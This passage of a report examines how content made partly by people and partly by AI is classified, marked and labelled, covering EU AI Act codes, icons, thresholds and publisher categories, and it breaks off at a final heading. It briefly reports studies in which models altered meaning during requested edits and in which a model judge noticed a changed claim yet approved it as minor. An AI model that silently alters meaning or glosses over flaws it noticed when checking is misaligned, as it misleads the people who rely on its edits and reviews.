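# Content Made Partly by People and Partly by AI: How It Is Classified, Labelled and Regulated

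## What mixed human and AI content is, and who needs to sort it

Semi-synthetic material is text, imagery, sound, video or data that comes partly from people or the real world and partly from an AI system. Examples include a student's essay half rewritten by a language model, and a survey dataset in which a statistician has kept one column and generated the others. Mixtures of this kind are older than today's AI. De Vries notes in *Synthetic data and generative machine learning* that statisticians have for decades practised imputation, which is filling a gap in a dataset with a calculated guess at the missing value. Generative models, which learn patterns from examples and produce new instances of them, now write and draw well enough for their part to pass unnoticed beside the human part. Lawmakers have also begun to attach duties to the AI-generated part, so somebody has to decide which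 items contain enough of it for the duties to apply.

### Content and data

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system generates or alters for people to read, see or hear. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of techniques by NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI". This definition includes mixtures of human and AI work but leaves open how much alteration is significant. NIST concentrates on changes that meaningfully affect how people interpret the content.

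The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, requires companies to mark synthetic content. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret that law and similarly count content mixed with human-created material as synthetic. Because "synthetic" in official use can include human work, this report uses "fully AI-generated" for material that a model produces with nothing from a person except instructions.

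Synthetic data is a different thing with a similar name. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes it in its guidance page *Synthetic data* as artificial data from an algorithm that reproduces the patterns and statistical properties of a real dataset. Analysing the synthetic data should give nearly the same results as analysing the original. If the algorithm replaces only some of the variables, the dataset is partially synthetic.

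Whether something is content or data depends on how it is used. De Vries imagines a model that learns from photographs of convicted criminals and generates faces of people who do not exist. Those faces would be data if a researcher shared them in place of the sensitive originals or an engineer used them to train a camera, but content if someone put them on a website for visitors to look at. The standard of quality also depends on the use. A table of invented patients can be excellent data even though no row describes a real person, because only the totals and correlations matter. A news photograph of invented people would be a fake if it were presented as a record of an event.

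An item can also change from content to data. A newspaper article is content on the day it appears and data once a company collects it to train a language model. The distinction affects regulation because the European Commission excludes output that passes only between machines, with no human exposed to it, from the duty to mark.

### Three examples

Three invented cases recur in the sections that follow.

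Example A is a news article. A reporter attends a council meeting on the closure of a public swimming pool and writes 600 words. She asks a language model to polish them, and it corrects the grammar and tidies some clumsy phrases. She then asks it to restructure the piece, and it moves the vote to the top, merges several paragraphs and rewrites most of the sentences. Every fact and quotation still comes from her notes.

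Example B is a news photograph. An editing tool removes a parked van near the edge of the frame and fills the gap with a plausible stretch of street. It then extends the background on both sides so the picture fits a wide banner. Most of the pixels are still the ones the camera recorded.

Example C is a hospital table with three columns and one row for each of 1,000 patients. The diagnoses are real, but a model generated the ages and postcodes. The ICO uses nearly the same example to explain partial synthesis, a dataset of emergency admissions in which the locations and admission times are generated and the causes of admission are real.

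Two thirds of the values in example C are artificial, compared with perhaps a small fraction of the pixels in example B. These proportions are a poor measure of how much the real and artificial parts matter. If one of the 1,000 patients has an extremely rare disease, the single real value in that row may be enough to identify them. Removing the van from the photograph may change what the picture appears to record if the van belonged to the police.

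### Generated, manipulated, assisted

The European Commission treats content as generated when a system produces new material, such as a song from a written prompt, and as manipulated when a system alters existing content, which may itself be synthetic. Example B is AI-manipulated on this reading, although the street where the van stood and the new strips of background are generated. One file can therefore contain both, and the term for the whole file depends on whether one considers the original photograph or the generated areas.

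Unlike "generated" and "manipulated", which describe what happened to the material, "AI-assisted" describes a division of labour in which a person makes the work and the model helps. How much help the term allows is unsettled. The glossary for AI companies in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, defines 22 terms but not "AI-assisted", and NIST's glossary doesn't define it either. People use the term for anything from running a spellchecker to having a chatbot turn four bullet points into a finished page. The reporter in example A could honestly call her article AI-assisted after the polishing, and also after the restructuring, when few of her sentences remain.

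Some writers classify content by degree instead of choosing between categories. In *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) use a four-stage scale borrowed from food. The first stage is raw content, such as a photograph straight from the camera. The second is minimally edited content, such as human prose run through a grammar checker or a photograph with adjusted contrast. The third is "ultra-processed" content, in which software swaps one face for another or paraphrases whole paragraphs, and the fourth is fully synthetic content. They trace the harms they worry about, such as deception and loss of trust, to the last two stages. Example A moves in one afternoon from raw to minimally edited to nearly ultra-processed. The scale describes that movement well, but it has no cutoff for a publisher who must decide whether to attach a notice.

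### Marks, labels and the people responsible for them

There are two ways to disclose that AI was used in making an item. Marking puts a signal in the file for software to detect, while labelling puts a notice, such as an icon or a spoken warning, where people will see or hear it.

The two main kinds of mark are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is stored alongside the content, in fields of the file that record facts such as the date and the device. A company can sign it cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. A watermark, as NIST explains, is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels or the words. To watermark text, a model usually favours certain words over near equivalents, in a pattern that a detector can pick up but a reader won't notice.

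A word-processor file can hold metadata, but the bare words on a web page or in a chat window cannot, so anyone who copies the article in example A out of the file leaves the metadata behind. A watermark survives the copying because it consists of the words. Very short passages contain too little text to hold a dependable watermark pattern, so the European Commission's Code exempts text under 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models work in.

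Neither form has to show how much of the content came from AI. The basic metadata that the Code asks for records whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, so the photograph with the missing van and a picture generated entirely by AI could be marked the same way. A fuller provenance record, which stores who or what made a file and how it was later changed, could distinguish the two, but the European Commission does not require companies to keep one.

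The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. It is responsible for marking. A deployer uses the system professionally and decides what to use it for. It is responsible for any labelling the law requires. In example A, the company behind the language model is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer. The reporter is not a separate deployer because he or she is an employee acting under the newspaper's instructions. A social network that only carries the article is neither a provider nor a deployer, and neither is a private person who retouches a holiday picture. If the newspaper retrained the model on its own archive and put the result into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

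This division is awkward for mixed material. The provider's system alters the text but has no record of what the newspaper does with it afterwards, and the newspaper may have only a rough idea of how much the model changed the draft.

### Who needs a classification

Readers and viewers want to know how far to trust content, but a label helps less with this than its prominence suggests. The European Commission's Code states that disclosure informs people that content has an artificial origin and is not meant to tell them whether it is trustworthy. Similarly, NIST notes that an authentic picture can mislead when someone takes it out of context.

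Regulators need a test that they can apply consistently to thousands of items and defend when a company objects. They need it to decide whether a provider had to mark an item and whether a deployer had to label it. Whether the item is lawful is a separate matter. A labelled fake that defames someone is still defamatory, and de Vries warns against "fetishizing" the line between synthetic and real when that line does not divide legal from illegal content.

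Copyright offices and courts look for human authorship, because most legal systems protect only expression created by a person. Marks are of little use to them. The European Commission says the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who created it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for that purpose.

Privacy authorities look first at the people the material describes. Under EU data protection law, data is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the EDPB, the board of the EU's privacy authorities. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that one dataset may be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A hospital that still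 has the original records might therefore have to protect the table in example C, while an outside researcher might not. Vallevik, Befring and colleagues argue in *Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare* (2025) that uncertainty over how the law applies to synthetic health data creates an administrative burden and limits the data's benefits.

Developers of AI models sort material before training on it to avoid model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh suggest that concern about model collapse may partly explain why AI companies volunteered to watermark their output. But developers also deliberately generate training data where real examples are scarce, such as data on car accidents for self-driving vehicles. They therefore have more reason to ask how much of an item is synthetic and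 which system produced it than whether it contains anything synthetic.

### Five questions about one article

Put the swimming-pool article in front of all five parties, first polished and then restructured, and their questions come apart.

| Who asks | Question about the article | Does the restructuring change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Is the account accurate, and did a reporter gather it? | Only if the model introduced an error or shifted the emphasis |
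| Regulator | Did the model go beyond ordinary editing, and does anyone answer for the published text? | Probably on the first point; the second depends on the newspaper |
| Copyright office | Which parts of the wording and arrangement did a person create? | Yes, since the model chose the order and much of the wording |
| Privacy authority | Could someone identify the people it describes? | No, since the councillors' names are still there |
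| Developer | How much of the wording came from a model? | Yes, by a large margin |

Suppose instead that the model changed only the councillors' names in the reporter's draft, replacing them with invented ones. The developer would hardly care about a dozen changed words, and the copyright office would still find a human author, but the reader would have a false report. The privacy authority would have to ask whether the date and the details of the vote still identified the real councillors.

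The parties also work from different evidence. A reader sees the finished page. A copyright office can ask the applicant to explain who wrote what, and a regulator can ask the newspaper how it reviewed the text. A developer who gathers millions of pages from the web usually gets only the text, without the drafts, the metadata or the newspaper's label, and has to estimate from it how much the model wrote.

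## Why there is no sharp line between AI-assisted and AI-generated

The first draft of the European Commission's Code of Practice treated AI-assisted and AI-generated content as separate categories with different disclosure requirements. The second draft dropped the distinction. The Commission presented the change as a simplification, but AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a newsletter article about the drafts, suggests that it had tried to define the boundary and failed. There is a general argument for expecting that failure, whoever does the drafting:

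1. AI's contribution to an item comes in degrees.
2. It varies along several dimensions: the share of the words, the source of the ideas, the change in meaning, and how far a person selected and controlled the result.
3. These dimensions can disagree about which of two items owes more to AI.
4. The finished item often does not show how it came about.
5. Ordinary editing tools now contain AI, so mixed items are common.

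The conclusion is that any single threshold between AI-assisted and AI-generated will misclassify some items.

AI's contribution to a work can be large on one dimension and small on another, so a threshold can misclassify even works that are far from it. If the contribution varied only by degree, a threshold would still be arbitrary, but people could accept it as they accept a voting age.

### Degrees and the paradox of the heap

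*MixDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting AI edits, describes a range from correcting grammar, through paraphrasing, to rewriting most of a text. That range has no natural boundary. A model can change any number of words in the 600-word swimming-pool article, from none to all. Researchers who sort texts into "low" and "high" AI involvement therefore have to choose the cutoff themselves. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) gives the proportion of texts in each class for each threshold.

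Philosophers have known this kind of problem since antiquity as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. If both statements are true, two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, nor, absurdly, do a million. By the same reasoning, someone who removes grains one at a time from a heap of a million would have to call the last grain a heap.

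Suppose a reporter writes a 600-word article and a model replaces it one word at a time until every word is the model's. After the first replacement, the article is AI-assisted at most. Replacing one more word never seems to turn an AI-assisted article into an AI-generated one. By that reasoning, the final version is still AI-assisted, although the reporter wrote none of its words. The same reasoning would classify an article as AI-generated if a model wrote it and a reporter then replaced every word, one at a time.

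Most philosophers think that the repeated step must fail somewhere, but they disagree about how, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can find it, so replacing the 341st word, for example, might make the article AI-generated. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making the term precise. Each way has a cutoff, so it is true that a cutoff exists, but no single number is the cutoff on all of them. Degree theorists say that "this article is AI-assisted" becomes gradually less true as more words are replaced. The philosopher Diana Raffman argues that a competent speaker may stop applying a vague word at any of several permissible but arbitrary places. None of these theories provides a cutoff that a lawmaker could use, but Raffman's explains how two sensible editors could draw the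 line in different places without either being wrong.

The comparison with a heap is only partly apt because words, unlike grains of wheat, are not interchangeable. A sorites argument needs a series ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word such as "heap" applies, with only slight differences between neighbours (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The scoring method for recipes in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) deducts many points for changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams, but none for changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms.

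One study tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. It gave them pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, even the three strongest models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The damage came from infrequent but severe errors that compounded. A single step in a chain of AI edits can therefore make a decisive difference, at least to the document's accuracy.

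Style also changes unevenly when software paraphrases a text repeatedly. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) takes its name from the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. In the study, software paraphrased texts three times in a row, and a classifier then picked the author from seven candidates, one human and six models. When ChatGPT did the paraphrasing, most of what identified the original author disappeared in the first rewrite. The classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 for the originals to 0.33 after the first pass, then to 0.31 and 0.29 after the second and third.

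The paradox therefore applies well to the number of words replaced, but poorly to what the words mean or whose style they show. The meaning may change at a specific word, but that could be any word in the text.

### Ideas, control and meaning

*D2C-Routing* (2026), a paper on detecting text of mixed origin, treats the origin of a text's content separately from the origin of its wording. A model may reword facts supplied by a person, as in the restructured swimming-pool article, or a student may rewrite a chatbot's argument in her own style. A single score for how closely a text resembles AI output cannot distinguish these two cases.

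It is hard to tell whether an idea came from the person or the model, even when everyone involved is available to ask. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues that tracing who wrote which passage misses how the goals of the work took shape during the conversation with the model. According to findings cited in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), AI may have limited influence on the overall direction of a piece of work but more on smaller decisions, which users do not always recognise. In example A, the reporter decided that the article needed a new structure, but the choice to put the result of the vote first came from the model.

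People can also contribute by selecting and controlling what the AI produces. A person who writes and draws nothing may still reject 49 generated pictures and keep the fiftieth. Participants' comments in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, suggest that effort is a poor guide to this kind of contribution. One participant went back and forth with the system over the look of a road, eventually accepted its version and described the road as primarily the AI's. Another spent time exploring alternatives for a building but still credited the AI, because the idea had not been the participant's own. Participants could be mistaken about their own contributions, but their comments are evidence against measuring human control by the number of prompts or minutes.

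A model can change a text's meaning even when asked only for surface corrections. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays about self-driving cars and asked for several kinds of revision. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point. The model also had an expert's comments on the essay, which may have led it to do more than fix errors.

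A passage may be AI-generated and fully reviewed, or it may come out of a long conversation with a model and still be under strong human control. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, concludes that no single scale can capture distinctions like these.

### Four versions of one article

Suppose the newspaper has four versions of the 600-word article about the swimming pool. In the first, a model corrected 20 words. In the second, it reworded every sentence, replacing 450 words, without changing any claim. In the third, it changed only the figure for the pool's annual cost, from £40,000 to £400,000. For the fourth, a model wrote a draft from the council's published agenda, choosing the angle and the points to cover. The reporter then rewrote half of the draft and checked every claim against her notes from the meeting.

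| Version | Words from the model | Claims changed from the reporter's notes | Source of the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words corrected | 20 (3%) | 0 | Reporter |
| Every sentence reworded | 450 (75%) | 0 | Reporter |
| One wrong figure inserted | 1 (0.2%) | 1 | Reporter |
| Model's draft, half rewritten | 300 (50%) | 0 | Mostly the model |

The version that owes most to AI is different in each column. The reworded article ranks first by words, the half-rewritten draft ranks first by ideas, and the article with the wrong figure ranks first by claims, although it ranks last by words.

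If text counted as AI-generated once 30% of its words came from a model, the reworded article and the half-rewritten draft would be AI-generated, but the wrong figure would count as AI assistance. Lowering the threshold does not help, because any word count low enough to include the wrong figure, which is a one-word error, would also include the 20 harmless corrections. A threshold of one changed claim would include the wrong figure but miss the article whose angle and topics came from a model.

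Combining the columns into one index requires somebody to choose the weights, and that choice can change which version scores highest. For example, each version could get a score from 0 to 1 for the model's share of its words, a second score of 1 if a claim changed, and a third of 1 if the ideas came mostly from the model. If the three scores count equally, the half-rewritten draft scores highest at 0.50, ahead of the wrong figure at 0.33 and the reworded article at 0.25. If words carry 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each, the reworded article scores highest at 0.60. If claims carry 60% and the others 20% each, the wrong figure scores highest, also at 0.60.

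The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a form of vagueness in which people who use a word such as "intelligent" can disagree about which qualities matter and how to combine them, as well as how much is enough. People can disagree about "AI-generated" in the same ways.

The article with 20 corrections is a clearer case. It scores low in every column and stays at the bottom of the index unless a changed claim is given almost no weight compared with the words, and hardly anyone would call it AI-generated.

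Heavy rewording can also hide a changed claim from whoever checks the text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one small change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly" before a measurement. Four language models judged whether each altered passage kept the original meaning. When one of the models had first reworded everything around the altered sentence, the judges' rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. One judge noticed that "often" had become "always" but approved the passage, calling the shift minor. The rewording sometimes changed the meaning in other ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of new wording. However, those extra changes should have given the judges more reason to reject the passage. A short checklist that mentioned certainty, frequency and scope cut wrong approvals to at most one for three of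 the judges, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. All the judges were models, and human editors might do better or worse.

### What the finished item leaves out

A reader could not have filled in the table from the texts alone. The article with the wrong figure looks like any other article, and the half-rewritten draft does not show who chose its angle. Software that estimates AI editing has the same limit unless someone supplies a record of how the text was produced.

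*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) examines a measure that uses a person's instructions to a model to estimate the human share of the result. The measure could rate the same articles as mostly human or mostly machine-made, depending on which instructions the evaluator saw. Even a complete log of the instructions would not show who wrote them, because a prompt that a person typed looks the same as one pasted in from another model.

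Better evidence would resolve only some of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question has an answer but the available means cannot find it, from absolute ones, which no method of inquiry could settle. The photograph in example B is at worst a relative case, because the original camera file would show whether software removed a van. The restructured swimming-pool article may be an absolute one, because an editor could watch a recording of the reporter's whole afternoon and remain unsure whether the article still counts as AI-assisted. *When No One Owns the Judgment* makes a similar point about responsibility. A record of who contributed what is evidence for deciding who should answer for a harmful judgement, but it does not settle the question.

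### AI in ordinary editing tools

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh give examples of editing software that office workers and students know well: Grammarly for corrections, Quillbot for paraphrasing and Photoshop for pictures. Abdulhai and colleagues say that over a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing.

Setting the threshold at zero, so that any use of AI counts, would put an article with one AI-corrected comma in the same class as an article that a model wrote from a headline. The rule could work if AI were a rare and separate tool, but when most writers use some AI, a label based on it gives readers little information.

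The name of a command does not guarantee what the model did, so it is an unreliable way to separate assistance from generation. Under such a rule, correcting grammar would count as assistance and drafting as generation, but the reversed sentence about self-driving cars came from a request to correct grammar. Many programs also offer both functions in the same window, and a writer can accept a corrected comma and a new paragraph within seconds of each other.

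### The defence of arbitrary thresholds

Many arbitrary legal cutoffs work well. Speed limits are useful even though driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30. A law without a numerical cutoff can be worse. New York once prohibited driving at a speed that would "endanger the life, limb or property of any person". In *People v. Firth* (1957), the court held this law void for vagueness (*General Speed Statute Void for Vagueness*).

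A chosen cutoff does not have to match a hidden fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people judge such a choice by its simplicity, its fit with existing usage and its fruitfulness, because they could not establish its truth. A cutoff in a series of edits has no authority by itself, but a legislature can give it legal force.

This objection defeats the argument from degrees. If 30% of the words is a useful threshold, nobody needs to explain why it is better than 31%. The objection also exposes a weakness in the argument's conclusion. Speed limits misclassify some drivers too, including careful ones on empty roads, so misclassifying some items is not enough reason to reject a threshold. The number of errors and the harm they do matter more.

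A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues shows that an arbitrary line can be useful. They gave 55 people access to a language model while writing an essay and separated those who had used it to generate less than 40% of the text from the heavier users. The lighter users' essays resembled those of a group who had no model. The heavier users rated their own essays as less creative and less in their own voice. The cutoff was good enough for this comparison, although nothing suggests that 35% would have been worse. The researchers could apply it because they had the participants' own estimates and full transcripts to check them against.

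Regulators seldom have such transcripts, which is one reason the comparison with speed limits is too generous. Speed is a single quantity closely related to danger, and a police officer can measure it from the roadside. The model's share of the words is only weakly related to whether an article misleads anyone, as the wrong figure shows, and an outsider can only estimate it. The count also depends on what qualifies as a change. If a model moves an 80-word paragraph without altering it, the number of changed words could be 80 or zero. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues more generally that lawmakers cannot eliminate vagueness from the law and, more tentatively, that the resulting uncertainties are not marginal.

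How much harm a wrong classification does depends on its consequences. Kolber, in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, complains that courts and scholars often place cutoffs on a spectrum without knowing the consequences of crossing them. Wrongly making a newspaper print a small icon does much less harm than wrongly imposing a large fine, so a threshold that is acceptable for the icon may be unacceptable for the fine. Kolber suggests "smoothing" the law where possible, so that less depends on which side of a line a case falls. For AI content, this might mean replacing a label that is either present or absent with a notice that describes what the model did.

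### Clear cases and separate purposes

AI-assisted and AI-generated content differ even though no sharp line separates them. *Drawing the Line*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, uses the term "line-drawing fallacy" for the argument that two things are no different because there is no definite line between them. Some things are clearly red even though red shades into orange. AI Central contrasts a photographer who removes a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who generates a picture of a politician from a written prompt. Both use generative AI, but nobody needs an exact threshold to tell the two cases apart.

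If nearly all content were this clear, a threshold anywhere in the middle would sort it well enough. How far the objection limits the conclusion therefore depends on how many items lie in between. Abdulhai and colleagues cite figures for a 2026 machine-learning conference that suggest there are many. A detector classed 21% of about 75,000 peer reviews as AI-generated, and the same analysis found that AI had edited or generated parts of the text in a further 39% of papers. A category for mixed items would make each mistake less serious, because an article could be put in the neighbouring category instead of the opposite one, but it would also create two blurred boundaries instead of one.

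Clear cases also help less when the dimensions lead to different classifications. The edit that left one wrong figure in the article is clearly light by word count, but it also clearly damages the article's accuracy.

A more serious objection is that readers, copyright offices and developers want to know different things about an article, so each could have its own threshold instead of sharing one. The versions do not conflict within any one column of the table. Tripto and colleagues similarly concluded that who counts as the author should depend on the task. On news articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased once, their classifier scored 0.26 when the original author was treated as the right answer and 0.65 when ChatGPT was.

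This shows that workable lines can be drawn, but not that one line can serve every purpose. That is a problem for a label that everybody sees, because the half-rewritten draft might count as AI-generated for one purpose and AI-assisted for another, and a single icon cannot express both.

Applying separate thresholds still requires evidence. The newspaper could find the wrong figure by comparing the published article with the reporter's notes, but a regulator could do so only if the newspaper had kept the notes and handed them over.

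## Category schemes and records of how content was made

People who cannot agree on a threshold can still describe a few categories of content in words and give examples of each. In December 2025, the EU's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written for the European Commission by six independent experts including Bontcheva and Bechmann, proposed a "common taxonomy" with two categories. Another approach is to record each edit as it happens, so that anyone who needs to classify the content can do so later. News organisations and software companies have developed standards for such records, and the Code asks AI companies to attach a simple version to their output.

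### The two categories of December 2025

Fully AI-generated content was content "fully and autonomously generated by the AI system without human authored authentic content". Prompts did not count as human-authored, because the examples included images, video and audio that a system produced from prompts. AI-assisted content was a mixture of human and AI work. Images, audio and video counted only if the AI affected the meaning, the factual accuracy, the emotional tone or some other element that might falsely appear authentic. Text on matters of public interest counted only if the AI substantially affected the content.

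Some examples of AI-assisted content were obvious, such as replacing a face or a voice. Others were common editing tasks: removing an object from a picture, adding AI text to a person's text, and rewriting or summarising something a person wrote. Bontcheva and colleagues also listed alterations that look small but change the context. Removing background noise can make an interview at a demonstration sound as if it took place in a studio. A colour adjustment can change someone's skin tone, and a beauty filter can change their apparent age. Most noise removal and colour correction has no such effect and would have stayed outside the category, because changes were classified by their effect rather than their size.

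This made "AI-assisted" narrower than in everyday use. The polished swimming-pool article belonged to neither category, because the corrections had no substantial impact on the content. It was in a third group, human work with trivial help from AI, which had no name. A reader who saw "AI-assisted" on an article might have thought AI had helped a little with the wording, when the publisher meant that it had affected the substance.

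The AI-assisted category also covered articles written almost entirely by AI. If a model wrote a 2,000-word article from a prompt and an editor added one genuine quotation from a councillor, the article would have counted as AI-assisted because it contained human-authored material. It would have been in the same category as the restructured swimming-pool article, in which every fact came from the reporter's notes.

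The experts wanted the categories to help the public distinguish "different degrees of deceitful content". But a real recording of a mayor that software had altered to change "will not" to "will" would have counted only as AI-assisted, while a fully generated video of an ordinary street would have fallen into the apparently more serious category.

Deployers would have used the taxonomy to identify which content needed a label and to choose between two versions of the label. They would also have had to train staff to apply the taxonomy. Outsiders could have reported mislabelled items, which the deployer would have had to correct without undue delay, so a disagreement over an item's category might have become a compliance issue.

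Bontcheva and colleagues planned to link the label to metadata inside the file, which would record the kind of operation the AI performed, such as editing or generation. A later, interactive version of the icon would have used this metadata to show exactly what AI had generated or changed.

### The removal of the categories in March 2026

The second draft appeared on 5 March 2026 without the taxonomy. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) gives general reasons: a simpler text, more flexibility for signatories and a lighter compliance burden. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) add in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they made measures voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. They do not name the taxonomy there, but it fits the description, because the Act requires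 deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content but not to what extent.

Lawyers for businesses welcomed the change. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the two categories a significant and continuing burden for deployers and their removal a step towards a checklist. AI Central objected that the Commission had left the decision to the companies it was regulating, without criteria, five months before the rules took effect. It considered this gap worse than the unfinished marking technology, because engineers can solve a technical problem but can't determine which content the rules cover.

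The taxonomy helped deployers choose between two labels and decide whether an item needed a label at all, and Cooley and AI Central were mostly discussing different uses. Choosing between the labels takes work, and dropping that step has little legal effect because the deployer has the same duty to disclose whichever label it chooses. Deployers still have to decide whether an item needs a label. The first draft gave limited guidance on this, since a deployer had to judge what counted as a "substantial" impact, but its list of examples was some help.

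The criticism was fair in March but is weaker now. Both drafts left definitions and exceptions to separate Commission guidelines, which now supply a test based on standard editing and substantial alteration. Applying that test still requires judgement. In June, when the guidelines were still in draft, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) listed the difference between a deepfake and ordinary editing among the questions that authorities would have to settle case by case. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered imagery or sound that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

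The loss of the second label mattered more to readers than to regulators. Miotto and Helberger, academics who commented on the first draft, had welcomed the taxonomy because people may take a plain "AI-generated" label to mean that AI made the whole item. Their research programme, AlgoSoc, has also argued that labels should reflect how much AI was involved.

The March draft kept part of the distinction as optional wording. Deployers could put "Generated with AI" or "Manipulated with AI" beside the letters "AI", and could add a second layer of detail about what AI had changed. Bontcheva and colleagues also allowed a publisher to label only the AI-written part of a text. This works well for an AI summary in a box above a reporter's article, but not for the restructured swimming-pool article, because the model changed nearly every sentence.

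### The icons of June 2026

The Commission published the final Code on 10 June 2026, again without a taxonomy but with three free icons. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, gives the wording of two of them as "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED". The European Commission explains when to use each icon:

- The "generated" icon is for content that AI made entirely, with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. The examples include an invented video of politicians and an AI-generated news summary.
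- The "modified" icon is for existing human-made content that AI has partly changed, turning it into a deepfake or into text on a matter of public interest. The examples are a photograph with a politician's face swapped in and pictures of an empty flat with AI furniture.
- The basic icon is for any other AI involvement, or for deployers who add their own wording or a second layer. One example is a video with the words "voices generated with" in front of the icon.

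These icons resemble the December categories but sort some items differently. The December examples of AI-assisted content included summaries of human-created text, so a model's summary of a reporter's story counted as AI-assisted. The Commission now gives news summaries as an example for the "generated" icon, although such summaries usually draw on articles that people wrote.

The order of the work also matters more than it did. In one version of the swimming-pool article, a model wrote the draft from the council's agenda and the reporter then rewrote half of it. That version would have counted as AI-assisted in December because it was a mixture with a large AI contribution. It now fits neither specific icon, because it contains human writing, so it is not fully generated, and it did not start as human-made content that AI then modified. A publisher who had to label it would need the basic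 icon or its own label.

The European Commission tested the icons with users in several EU countries. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that people noticed and understood the versions with a word such as "modified" significantly better. The Commission reports an improvement on every measure when a text label accompanied the basic icon, but gives no figures. The improvement may come from having any word next to the icon's two letters, so it is weak evidence that people benefit from the distinction between "generated" and "modified", and no evidence that two publishers would choose the same icon for the same item.

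The old distinction has therefore returned as an option, with a new name for the mixed category. Deployers may use the basic icon for everything or design an equivalent label. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission, but signing does not oblige a deployer to separate generated content from modified content. The "modified" icon shows that there was a human original, but the basic icon can appear both on a film in which AI changed one face and on a film made entirely by AI.

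### Nine uses of AI in academic manuscripts

Academic publishers chose finer categories. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from an international association of scientific, technical and medical publishers, describes nine uses of AI:

- improving the language or formatting of a manuscript
- writing or drafting text
- translating the author's text
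- refining how the manuscript presents data
- making or editing images for illustration only
- making or editing charts of research results
- making code more readable without changing what it does
- suggesting references
- presenting AI-generated content as though it were original research data

The categories describe activities, so one manuscript can belong to several of them. An author might translate a draft with one tool, polish the English with another and generate a decorative picture with a third, then declare all three uses. Nobody has to decide whether the whole manuscript is AI-assisted or AI-generated, or work out how to combine several kinds of AI contribution into one score. However, a busy reader may not want to read the resulting list.

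Some boundaries between the nine categories are as vague as the EU's. Improving the language applies to text "written primarily by humans", while drafting includes using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". A heavy edit could be either, and the choice affects disclosure because STM's earlier guidelines, from 2023, recommend that authors need not disclose language improvement. An author who asked for grammar corrections but got text with a changed meaning could still honestly report language improvement, because that was the request.

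The last category is the only one that the 2023 guidelines recommend prohibiting. It is easiest to apply to a wholly invented experiment. If a researcher published the hospital table in example C as a record of 1,000 real patients, the category's description would fit the generated ages and postcodes, since they are AI output presented as real data. But the example given with that description is content with no basis in real data, and the table's diagnoses are real.

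*Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, 2025) stresses that its classification does not harmonise publishers' policies. Each publisher decides which uses to permit, which uses authors must declare to editors and reviewers, and which uses the published article must mention. Two journals could therefore agree that a model drafted a paragraph and still treat it differently. Keeping the classification separate from policy is useful because people can agree on how to describe a use of AI before they agree on the rules for it.

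STM also declined to define AI, because people disagree about whether a traditional spellchecker counts. In doubtful cases, it recommends encouraging authors to state which tools they used and how. The system depends on authors remembering what they did and being willing to report it. Other groups have produced their own classifications. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* describes a follow-up effort to make disclosure more consistent.

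### Source types and edit histories

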